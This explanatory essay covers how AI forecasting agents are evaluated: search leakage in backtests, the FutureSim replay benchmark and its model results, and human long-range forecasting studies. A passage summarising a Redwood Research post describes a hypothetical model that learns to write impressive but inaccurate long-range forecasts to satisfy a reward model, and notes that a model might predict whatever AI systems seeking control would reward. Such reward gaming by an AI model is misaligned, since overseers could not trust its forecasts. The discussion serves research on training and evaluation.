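|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved live | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
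| Tavily, searched later | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched later | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, searched later | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |

The live results show a few apparent leaks because some outcomes were already public and the automated judge raised some false alarms. A forecaster that was barely better than chance on live evidence looked outstanding with Exa. The improvement with Serper was not statistically significant.

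These differences can change rankings as well as scores. Changing the search provider moved the later scores by up to 0.114. In the main *ForecastGym* test, where five models used the same saved results, the best and worst final scores differed by only 0.036. A comparison between two developers' published backtests could therefore mainly reflect whose search engine leaked more answers. Comparisons within one backtest are safer because every model gets the same questions and tools, but a model that is better at spotting leaked answers will still have an unfair advantage.

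All five models also did significantly worse than the market when they used evidence saved in real time. Their final scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.244, compared with the market's 0.176. FABENCH found parity instead, but the two tests used different questions and markets, so leakage may not explain the difference.

A frozen collection of saved pages seems to distort scores much less. Liptay and colleagues say that their agents were more accurate with saved pages than agents with access to the live web. Opus, using saved pages, scored 0.131, which was better than the older Gemini 3 Pro's 0.138 but slightly worse than the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.129, both with the same live web research. The models and prompts differed, so the comparison shows only that the saved pages gave roughly realistic scores, with no sign of the huge improvements that come from leaked answers.

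Some systems did well in both backtests and live tests. Foresight-32B, a small model that the company Lightning Rod trained on past events, scored 0.179 in a backtest, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model without that training. It later ranked first on live sports questions at Prophet Arena, another forecasting benchmark. The company Mantic uses backtests to choose between designs and has placed well in live Metaculus tournaments, although the version with its best-known backtest gains may not have competed. These examples are encouraging, but companies are more likely to publicise backtest gains that held up in live tests. Bot makers who never run backtests have also done well in live tournaments, so it is unclear how much backtesting helped the winners.

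## FutureSim, a three-month test of keeping forecasts up to date

In a backtest, an agent usually forecasts each question once, as of a single date. People who rely on forecasts also want them revised when news arrives, and an agent that makes good first forecasts may be bad at revising them. FutureSim, which Goel and colleagues published in May 2026, tests revision directly by replaying early 2026. Agents start on 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions and work through the next three months one day at a time. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, ended with the right answer ranked first on 25% of the questions, while several others scored worse than if they had made no forecasts.

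### Three months of news, one day at a time

A language model wrote the questions from Al Jazeera articles, using a method based on *OpenForecaster* (2026), a codebase from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that turns news into forecasting questions. Each question needs a short answer, such as a name or a country, and none are multiple choice. One asked who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister.

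Goel and colleagues started with more than 10,000 articles and ended with 330 questions. They removed questions that models could answer confidently from information up to June 2025, because these were too easy. They also removed questions that models still got wrong in April 2026 with full web access, because the recorded answer might have been wrong. Other questions had been settled too early. One was about which country a health agency would review alongside the United States at an April 2026 measles meeting, but a model with web search judged that public evidence already pointed to Mexico in November 2025.

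At the start of each simulated day, the agent receives an updated table of questions. For an open question, the table gives the background, the rule for settling it, the resolution date and the agent's current forecast. For a resolved question, it also gives the answer, so the agent can learn from its mistakes. The agent can search news articles published up to that day, drawn from a collection of 7.36 million articles from 141 outlets. About 7.12 million are available at the start, and roughly 2,800 more each day after that. The articles are copies saved at the time, and the agent cannot reach the live web, which prevents the main kinds of leakage.

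The environment defines only two actions. One submits or revises the forecast for a single question, and the other moves the simulation to the next day. The agent decides everything else, including which questions to research, when to revise a forecast and what to write in its notes. GPT 5.5 took about 4,000 actions in a run, or about 45 per simulated day. That is far too few to research every open question daily, so it had to choose which ones to research each day.

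### Scoring answers that the agent writes itself

An agent can name up to five possible answers to a question and give each a probability. The probabilities may add up to less than 100%, which leaves room for answers the agent has not thought of. The score, 1 minus the sum of the squared errors, simplifies to

Score = 2 × (probability given to the right answer) − (sum of all the squared probabilities)

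In the example on Goel and colleagues' project page, GPT 5.5 named five people who might become prime minister of Nepal. The squares of its five probabilities add up to 0.171, so the possible scores are:

| New prime minister | GPT 5.5's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Balendra Shah | 34% | 0.51 |
| Khagendra Sunar | 18% | 0.19 |
| Sushila Karki | 12% | 0.07 |
| Kulman Ghising | 8% | −0.01 |
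| Gagan Thapa | 5% | −0.07 |
| Anyone else | 23% left over | −0.17 |

Shah took office, so the forecast scored 0.51. If Ghising or Thapa had won, the agent would have lost points even though it had named the winner, because it had put much more probability on other people.

The rule is proper if the listed answers are distinct. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, its expected score equals the sum of their squares, which is 0.17 here and is never negative. An agent with little knowledge can put small probabilities on its guesses, or make no forecast and score zero. A clearly negative average over many questions is therefore a sign of overconfidence, not of limited knowledge alone.

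An agent that gives one answer to each question, always with the same probability, has a negative average score if that probability is more than twice its accuracy. For example, if the agent is right 25% of the time, its average score is positive when it says 25%, zero when it says 50% and negative when it says anything above 50%.

Agents are instructed to maximize their score averaged over all the days a question is open, so they score higher if they make good forecasts early and replace bad ones quickly.

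### Matching answers, and the trouble with longer forecasts

The same answer can be worded in different ways, so FutureSim uses another language model, DeepSeek V3.2, to judge whether a forecast is right. The model receives the question, one of the agent's answers and the recorded answer, and replies yes or no. It is told to accept different wording with the same meaning. It is also told to accept an answer that is more specific than the recorded one, so "David Raya" matches "Raya", but to reject a vaguer one such as "a goalkeeper". FutureSim uses a similar prompt to group an agent's answers that mean the same thing, so that one person isn't listed twice under two spellings.

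A full run needs more than 10,000 of these judgments, which cost less than $50 in total. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct answer, the score falls by twice the probability the agent gave that answer, so the error matters most when the agent was confident. For Shah, it would have lowered the score from 0.51 to −0.17.

This method works because each true answer is a short phrase. There is no accepted way to grade a longer written forecast, such as a page on how a war will develop over the next year. A scoring rule needs distinct outcomes, a probability for each, and a way to tell which one occurred. A page of prose contains many claims that overlap or depend on each other, often without probabilities, and some may turn out to be only partly true.

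The 7% forecast about colds that Astral Codex Ten obtained from FutureSearch came with four written reasons: the biology was hard, the project's timeline was tight, few people would bother with nasal sprays for a mild illness, and nobody measured colds well enough to confirm a halving. If colds have not halved by 2040, the forecast will earn a good score, but the outcome won't show which reasons were right. Very different views of the future can produce the same forecast, since four independent requirements with a 51% chance each give about 7%, as do three near-certain requirements and one with a 7% chance. If the fourth reason is correct, the forecast may never get a score.

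If a grader split the prose into separate claims and marked each one, a forecaster could raise its average by adding safe claims, and someone would still have to decide what each claim means. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), the author marked their own ten predictions about AI in August, with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. One was about whether an AI could play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The author counted this as settled after Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours, which seemed not far from the time a child would take. That is reasonable, but another grader might expect a ten-year-old to be faster, or object that Fable had helped to grade its own result. A page of connected argument would leave much more to the grader's judgment than these one-sentence predictions, which had stated criteria.

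### Results for five models

Goel and colleagues tested GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and three open-weight models, which anyone can download (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus). They ran each model three times at its highest reasoning setting, in a standard coding harness such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The runs took from about 500 to more than 4,000 tool calls.

GPT 5.5 was the most accurate and had the best score from the first day to the last. It was the only model to start with a positive score. Opus 4.6 started lower and improved substantially. The three open-weight models finished below zero in these harnesses. The number of actions each model took explains part of the ranking, since GPT 5.5 took the most and Qwen, which finished last, took the fewest. But Opus did much better than DeepSeek with a similar number of actions.

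An accuracy of 25% in FutureSim is not directly comparable to accuracy on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets half right. FutureSim doesn't supply a list of possible answers, so guessing gets almost none right. The questions left after filtering were also hard. Goel and colleagues compared the final answers of the top four models and found that all four were right on 33 questions and none was right on 229. Some of those 229 may have been practically impossible to foresee, so the highest achievable score is probably far below 100%.

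The results also depend heavily on the harness. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen forecast on the first day and then skipped from one day to the next, so Goel and colleagues added instructions that encouraged the models to keep updating. The researchers also built their own harness, which clears the model's context each day, shows the model how much context it has left, keeps separate notes for each question, and requires the model to update those notes before it moves on. They developed this harness with an older model on questions from mid-2025, so they did not tune it to the test questions.

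With the new harness, the open-weight models became much more accurate and finished above zero. Opus also gave better-calibrated forecasts than it had in Claude Code. The finding that the open-weight models do worse than no forecast therefore applies to their use in ordinary coding harnesses, which were designed for a different job. FutureSearch, which has run the same models and prompts through its own harness and through AI companies' software kits, notes that comparisons of harnesses are much rarer than comparisons of models. On live questions, developers can't hold enough constant to isolate the harness's effect.

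### How forecasts went wrong

GPT 5.5 was often confident in its wrong answers, giving 27.4% of them a probability of at least 50% and 9.1% a probability of at least 75%. These shares alone don't prove overconfidence, because a good forecaster will also get some 50% forecasts wrong. But at 25% accuracy, they imply about 68 wrong answers with a probability of at least 50%, compared with about 82 right answers in total. Even if GPT 5.5 had put at least 50% on every right answer, only 55% of its answers at or above that level would have been right. It was therefore overconfident unless most of those probabilities were only just above 50%.

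GLM 5.1 had the opposite problem. It assigned a probability of at least 50% to only 3.7% of its wrong answers, but it made the fewest updates, so it missed much of what the news revealed. Qwen forecast on only 36.7% of the questions. In its standard harness, its score got worse as the simulation went on because it became more confident in forecasts it had already made.

DeepSeek revised almost every forecast and improved a lot from a weak start. It lost points on answers such as "no new appointment", which predict that nothing will happen. Such predictions are often sensible outside the test but rarely right on questions written from news, so part of the lost points may reflect how Goel and colleagues chose the questions.

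FutureSim tested anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an earlier estimate, by starting every model from Qwen's weak first forecasts. GPT 5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM improved less and Qwen barely improved. No model's score got back to zero by the end, even though the models received feedback showing that they were losing points as questions resolved. The stronger models score above zero when they start from their own forecasts.

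An agent that distrusted the inherited forecasts could easily have brought its score close to zero by cutting all of them on the first day, without reading any news. A wrong answer at 60% loses 0.36 points, while one at 10% loses only 0.01. However, agents in this harness have instructions not to redo a forecast from scratch unless they find specific new evidence, and to skip questions without any. Following those instructions makes sense only if the first forecasts are sound, and Qwen's were not. Some of the apparent anchoring may therefore come from the instructions, and repeating the experiment without them would show how much.

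On the 46 questions where every model revised its forecast at least once, scores rose quickly. Goel and colleagues suggest that strong evidence had probably appeared on these questions. Agents seem able to abandon a bad forecast when the news clearly contradicts it, and much of the harm to their scores comes from forecasts they don't revise.

Goel and colleagues also saw models treat reasons and lessons in their own earlier notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes later. An agent might, for example, write in January that a candidate has no real support, then rely on that note in March without checking the polls. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

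### What news, search and memory contribute

To find out where the accuracy came from, Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 under four conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation, but no new articles after the first day | 17.9% | Ends below zero |
| Full simulation with daily news | 24.8% | Above zero |
| Each question asked separately, one day before it resolves | 31.2% | No significant gain over the full simulation |
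| The same, but with one search per question | About 16% | Far below zero |

Daily news raised GPT 5.5's accuracy by about 7 percentage points in the simulation. Asking it each question separately at the last moment added another 6. The model could have read almost all the same articles in the simulation before each question resolved, so it gained only about half of what the news could have given it. It may have missed the rest because it anchored on earlier forecasts or divided its attention among hundreds of questions. Asking the questions separately removes both problems, so this test can't show which matters more.

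Without new articles, GPT 5.5 kept revising its forecasts and became more confident each time, until its score fell below zero. Frequent updating therefore helps only when there is new information. The separate questions produced more right answers but no better score, which means GPT 5.5 spread its probabilities badly over the possible answers. Reasoning helped mostly with assigning these probabilities. With reasoning switched off, the score fell sharply, while accuracy fell less. More reasoning improved both up to the second-highest setting, with little or no gain after that.

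With 330 questions, an accuracy of 25% typically varies by about 2.4 points depending on which questions happen to be chosen. The gaps of 6 and 7 points are probably real, since the agent faced the same questions each time, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

All three models in the memory test did worse when they could not save notes. With notes, an agent that found only weak or old evidence often kept its earlier, well-calibrated forecast. Without them, it tended to redo the forecast and move too far towards a plausible story. Notes protect agents from this drift, but they also let old mistakes persist. The test only compared having notes with having none, so it does not show what kind of notes would be best.

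In a small experiment with three copies of DeepSeek V3.2, seeing the group's average forecast also influenced how the agents updated. The copies worked at the same time, and their forecasts moved towards the average even though the scoring rewarded them for beating it. The forecasts of copies that worked alone grew further apart. This matters for systems that average several agents' forecasts, because averaging cancels fewer errors when the agents copy each other. In this run, however, accuracy was no worse and may have been slightly higher.

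Some of the questions had markets on Polymarket. GPT 5.5 was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl, where people had traded about $700 million, and on the Portuguese presidential runoff. It was much worse than the market on the Grammys and a British parliamentary by-election. On Nepal's prime minister, it followed the market's movements with a short delay, perhaps because it could read news articles but not social media. These comparisons suggest that its revisions responded to real evidence, but there are too few of them to show whether it would beat prediction markets in general.

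### One quarter, one news outlet and older models

All 330 questions resolved between 1 January and 28 March 2026. About three-quarters concern international politics, war or sport, and all come from Al Jazeera, so the results are weak evidence about forecasting in business or science. Many of the 78 questions on conflict may also depend on the same few wars. Running each model three times shows how much its results vary between runs, but every run uses the same events, and different models might do better in another quarter.

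The search tool returned only five short passages at a time from a fixed collection of news, and Goel and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what agents can do. Better tools would probably raise the scores, but they might do less to fix the anchoring and the overconfident notes, since those problems concern how agents use evidence they already have.

The five models now have successors, but Goel and colleagues' project page lists no results for the newer models. As with BTF-2, the newest models' training data may include the answers to the old questions. Goel and colleagues plan to update the questions and articles for new models, but scores on questions from different quarters are hard to compare.

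Newer models do forecast better on a related test. Between June and August 2026, FutureSearch ran Bench to the Future 3, a 2,386-question successor to BTF-2. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.132 (lower is better). The questions are yes-or-no or numeric, and models answer them from a fixed body of evidence, so the results don't show whether newer models more readily revise forecasts they made a month earlier.

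*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) used live events to study learning from feedback. Before each of the tournament's 104 matches, four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, searched for evidence, gave probabilities and placed a pretend $100 bet. Afterwards they received the final score and reviewed their forecast. But each match is a new question, so the agents never have to decide when to abandon an old forecast.

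### Predicting a world and acting in it

An agent's actions in FutureSim don't change the news. Goel and colleagues designed it this way because a replay that responded to the agent would have to invent events. But real forecasts can affect the events they describe. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says his company's forecasts are probably already having a small impact on markets, because some customers use them in trading.

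When a forecast changes the outcome, its Brier score no longer measures how well the agent understood the situation. If an agent gives an 80% chance that a strike will close a port, and a minister who reads the forecast settles the dispute and keeps the port open, the forecast gets a very poor score of 0.64, although it was useful and may have been accurate when the agent made it. A forecast can also cause the event it predicts, as when a warning that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money.

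To decide whether to step in, the minister also needs to compare the chance of a strike with and without mediation. Astral Codex Ten reports that researchers in the field think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at such conditional questions, and expect it to improve gradually. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the minister. If ministers mediate only in the worst disputes, strikes will be common when they mediate, even if mediation prevents many others.

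*Telling the Future* suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate. An agent that acts on its own forecasts, such as one running a shop in Vending-Bench or Anthropic's Project Vend, must also deal with the results of its earlier decisions. FutureSim can't test either skill because it replays real news, which shows only what happened without the agent's advice. Simulated worlds can also show what would happen if someone followed it, and *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses a strategy game to do this.

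## Forecasts that take years to resolve

No question in FutureSim stayed open longer than 94 days, and the contests in which agents matched people in 2026 used questions that resolved within months. But governments and charities often want forecasts for 2035 or 2050. No language-model agent has been scored on a ten-year forecast, because none existed ten years ago. The best evidence that anyone can forecast that far ahead comes from human forecasters, mainly from one small study.

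### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people who followed world politics to give probabilities for outcomes 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. After the last forecasts came due in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a national border would move. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly but not too rarely, which gave forecasters a fair chance. The 1997 forecasters counted as experts on a subject if they had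 written about it, and the others were highly educated generalists.

The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) and compares them with a forecaster who always states the share of events that in fact happened:

| Subject and lead time | Share that happened | Always stating that share | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
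| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nobody in 1997 could have known those shares, which makes them hard to beat. At 25 years, the nuclear experts had half the error of forecasts based on those shares. On borders, experts did no better than non-experts, and the forecasters' skill relative to the share-based forecasts fell from about 0.3 at five years to about 0.1 at 25.

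The raw errors exaggerate the loss of accuracy, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, and even a well-informed forecaster's Brier score usually rises with the base rate. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. As the forecast horizon lengthened from five to 25 years, the nuclear experts' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the non-experts' from 0.93 to 0.89. On border questions, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75.

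The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, attributes the difference to what he calls causal regularity. To build a bomb, a country needs certain technology, a strong motive and the ability to withstand foreign pressure. Borders can move for many unrelated reasons, and knowing why one moved may not help predict the next change. The nuclear experts gave India, Pakistan and North Korea chances of 71–75% at 25 years, while non-experts gave them 51–54%. The experts gave lower chances than non-experts to Taiwan (1% against 7%) and Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%). Both groups put Iran near 50%.

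India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only candidates that became nuclear powers, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year. The experts' success at spotting new nuclear powers therefore rests on two or three separate events. Their lead over non-experts was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treated 126 combinations of candidate, year and lead time as independent, which overstates the evidence.

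Forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and had to choose from a scale with nothing between 0 and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. Nuclear experts had put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and non-experts at 13%. A single such war before 2007 would have made the experts look like the worse judges, with an average score of 0.85 on their 10- and 25-year war forecasts, compared with 0.73 for the non-experts (higher is worse).

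### Old predictions that nobody can score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser reviewed long-range predictions from earlier decades to help Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, judge how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He found that past forecasting exercises teach very little, mainly because nobody can work out how accurate they were.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without stating what accuracy would count as reliable. Another predicted a central data store with "wide access" by 1991, which could mean access for thousands of people or for billions. Some precise forecasts were also hard to check. One from 1967 predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000. A later study found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed,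 and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Few forecasters had stated how confident they were. A reader commenting on Open Philanthropy's review on the Effective Altruism Forum cited a study of American technology predictions from 1890 to 1940, which found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. That record would be poor if the forecasters had been 90% confident in each prediction, but excellent if they had given each a 20% chance. Muehlhauser also commissioned a study of at least 400 old forecasts and found its results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

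The review is evidence that long-range forecasting is untested, not that it fails. It weakens arguments on both sides that rely on famous successes or failures. Muehlhauser noted that Tetlock's 25-year forecasts were about to resolve, and Tetlock and colleagues credit Muehlhauser's prodding for getting them to score the forecasts. He also questioned how far any such study would apply to his own employer, whose staff mostly make quick forecasts on loosely worded questions with no clear base rate.

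### Whether short-range skill carries over

A forecaster who predicts events a week ahead can learn from fifty outcomes a year, but one who forecasts 25 years ahead may see only one or two rounds of results in a career, too late to correct a bad habit. Developers replace their models within months, so no model will still be in use when its ten-year forecasts resolve.

Waiting longer doesn't necessarily produce much more evidence, because long-range errors tend to share causes. Someone who in 1985 expected the Soviet Union to last another half-century would have gone wrong on dozens of questions about borders, alliances and weapons. If n questions have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth only

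n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred questions are worth about five.

Base rates also appear to change over time. Four of Tetlock's 40 border questions had resolved yes after five years, a rate of 10%. If every border had kept the same risk in each five-year period, 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, would have changed after 25 years. That is about 16 borders, but only nine changed. Perhaps the world became calmer, or perhaps the most fragile borders changed first and left the more stable ones. In either case, a forecaster who extrapolated from the first five years would have overestimated the number of changes.

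The best argument that skill does carry over is that good forecasters use the same habits at every range, such as starting from a base rate and avoiding overconfidence. Another reader of Muehlhauser's review saw no clear reason why calibration should be much worse on long questions than on short ones. If it holds, people can estimate a forecaster's skill without waiting for outcomes. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster,

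expected Brier score = b(1 − b) − variance of the forecasts

where b is the base rate. A calibrated forecaster who knows little about 2050 will give nearly every question the base rate, and the small variance will reveal it at once. Some long-range questions may even be easier than short ones. Treisman's example is that economic development affects democracy more predictably over decades than over a few years.

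Tetlock's data give this argument some support. At 25 years, the average forecast was 6 percentage points too high on nuclear weapons and 3 points too low on borders, so calibration had not broken down. The group that forecast best on nuclear weapons at ten years still did best at 25. But on borders, the same care and education improved accuracy much less at 25 years than at five. Skill seems to last on subjects where the causes are stable, but a forecaster's short-range record does not show which subjects those are.

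Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it. On that curve, the nuclear experts would still beat a constant 50% forecast after a century, while the border forecasters would stop beating it soon after 50 years. These projections assume that the future will be as orderly as 1988–2022, and errors at only three lead times can't test that assumption.

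### The forecasts of AI progress that came out too low

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and related trends. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, at lead times of up to about three years. The institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

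| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations from people in the field for such misses. Some think the misses share one cause. Good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and since all AI abilities tend to advance together, a forecaster who misjudges the pace will be wrong about everything that depends on it. Others think the usual forecasting method fails in this field. Forecasters normally do best by starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, but in AI, people who reasoned from a big idea such as scaling laws (the regular improvement of models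 as they get more computing power and data) may have done better.

How surprising the results were depends heavily on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If one cause drove all four, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. A well-calibrated person who forecasts in many fields will see a few outcomes that unlikely.

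The experts' higher probabilities give some support to the second explanation, since the experts knew the field and relied less on general habits, but the climate questions weaken that support. Both groups expected too much progress on climate, and the experts were further off. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts may have been more optimistic about technology in general, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

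Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about slow trends or rare events that did not occur. The result fits Tetlock's finding that how skilled forecasters appear depends heavily on the subject.

New forecasts from separate periods would help to decide between the two explanations. Suppose a sound method has a 10% chance of underestimating progress by a certain amount, and an unsound method has a 50% chance. One such miss favours the unsound method by 5 to 1. Three in a row favour it by 125 to 1, provided that forecasters made each new set of forecasts after learning the last results. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence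 exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. But these forecasts also date from 2022, so another miss could come from the same mistake.

Astral Codex Ten describes a more recent case, which it counts as another underestimate. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous open problems in mathematics) that year. The forecasters already knew about the earlier misses, so this is evidence that their method is faulty. But it is one example from a list of failures, which leaves out times when AI progress was as slow as forecasters expected or slower. A fair test would fix the questions in advance and have some forecasters work from base rates and others from trends in computing power.

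According to the essay, the best AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, and this error is not easy to correct. Researchers at the institute told the author that if a user instructs a model to assume rapid AI progress, the model raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what that progress would imply for each one.

Participants' short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. People therefore can't yet choose between two conflicting views of that risk by checking which side has the better forecasting record. Nobody knows the long-range outcomes, so the result doesn't show that accurate short-run forecasters are bad at long-range questions.

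### Training on what resolves soon

Developers can train a model to forecast by rewarding it for accuracy on events after its knowledge cutoff. They can also train on these events in date order, so that the model never learns what happened in June before it makes a forecast in May.

This procedure favours short lead times. With twelve months of events, one-month questions can start at any point in the first eleven months, nine-month questions only in the first three, and questions longer than a year can't appear at all. The rewards for the longest questions also arrive last, when little training remains. A model might still learn general habits that help at long range, but the training includes no test of whether it has.

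Developers could instead have another model grade long-range forecasts immediately, by how convincing they look. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, illustrates the danger with an invented scenario. In August 2032, a model called Requiem predicts the next month's events better than the best humans do. People ask it about an election in November. Its reasoning looks more polished than usual, but events soon differ from its forecast, including intermediate events that Requiem should have been able to foresee.

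In the scenario, the developers rewarded Requiem for accuracy only on questions that resolved within about a month. A reward model graded its other forecasts without waiting for the outcomes, so Requiem learned to be accurate on short questions and impressive on long ones. It could have made a good three-month forecast, but its training had not rewarded accuracy at that range. The post has no experiment showing a real model behaving this way. Tests on short questions would miss this kind of failure, since Requiem's record on those was excellent.

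Arun proposes replacing one long forecast with a chain of short ones. In August, the model predicts the forecast it will make in September. In September, it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the election result. Developers score each forecast against the next one and the last against the result. If in August the model gives equal odds to a September forecast of 40% or 70%, its best answer under the Brier score is 55%. If every later forecast is honest, 55% is also its best estimate of the chance that the candidate will win.

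Small biases can add up along the chain. Suppose each forecast is, on average, a tenth of a percentage point higher than the one after it. This hardly matters over three months, but over a ten-year chain of monthly forecasts it adds up to 12 points. Training can correct this bias because each step produces a measurable error, but an error this small would be hard to detect in noisy data.

The chain must also end in a real outcome, or the model could earn full reward just by making its forecasts match each other. For a ten-year question, that outcome takes ten years. The model must also expect the developers to keep to the scheme, and its forecasts must not affect the event. Arun warns against using the method to ask whether AI systems will seize control, because a model might then predict whatever those systems would reward. The proposal could extend a model's useful range from one month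 to several, but it provides no early check on a forecast for 2050.

### One-year scores and models trained on old text

Researchers have only begun to score AI forecasts with long lead times. The three-year forecasts on ForecastBench are all still open at the end of 2026, so the longest completed lead time on its dataset questions is one year. Any one-year forecast already scored came from a system running in 2025 or earlier, and the systems that matched superforecasters in 2026 have no one-year results yet. Astral Codex Ten calls Tetlock's study the "lone bright spot" in research on long-range forecasts, but notes that it covers only humans.

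A model whose training data excludes recent decades would let researchers test long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans suggests training a model on text up to 2019 and asking it about events up to 2024. Researchers could check whether it predicted a pandemic, then give it the early reports and check whether it could predict what happened next.

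*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with a much earlier cutoff, trained on English text from before 1931. With 13 billion parameters, it was the largest model of this kind that its makers knew of in April 2026. They measured how poorly the model predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*, in bits per byte of text. The figure rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

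One would expect that pattern if the model's ability to anticipate events declined over a few decades, but the model wasn't asked to forecast. It gave no probabilities for events, so there is no Brier score to compare with Tetlock's. A description of a space launch might also score as surprising because the words are unfamiliar, even if the model would have given space travel a high probability.

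Some later text had slipped into the training data, which could also distort the curve. The model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, which would make events of the 1930s and 1940s less surprising to it. Part of its apparent foresight over the first two decades may therefore come from the leaked text. Levine and colleagues planned better filters and further tests of how forecasting changes with model size and lead time.

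The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* (2026) reports that the model called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as an age of steamships, railways and penny novels. These are only a few replies to open questions, and many well-informed people in 1930 would have given similar ones.

Such a model would be weaker than the agents of 2026, so even if it did badly on a proper set of scored questions, a stronger model might still do well. The 1930 model does worse on standard tests than a matching model trained on modern web text with the same computing power, partly because transcription software made many errors on the old pages. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect enough historical text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A model with a 2019 cutoff could train on much more and cleaner text, but by the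 end of 2026 there would be only seven years of outcomes to test it on.

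## Consistency checks and simulated worlds as scores that need no waiting

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until 2050, but researchers can test the forecaster now in two ways. They can check whether its forecasts contradict each other, which requires no outcomes. They can also have it forecast events in a simulated world, such as a strategy game, and then run the simulation forward. It is uncertain how well the results of either test carry over to real questions about distant years.

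### Contradictions as a trader's profit

Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance to each of two candidates for the same office. A trader who can use those forecasts as prices sells, for 60 cents each, two contracts that pay $1 if the named candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20, pays out at most $1, and keeps at least 20 cents whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a set of forecasts allows no Dutch book if and only if it is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts fit a single probability distribution.

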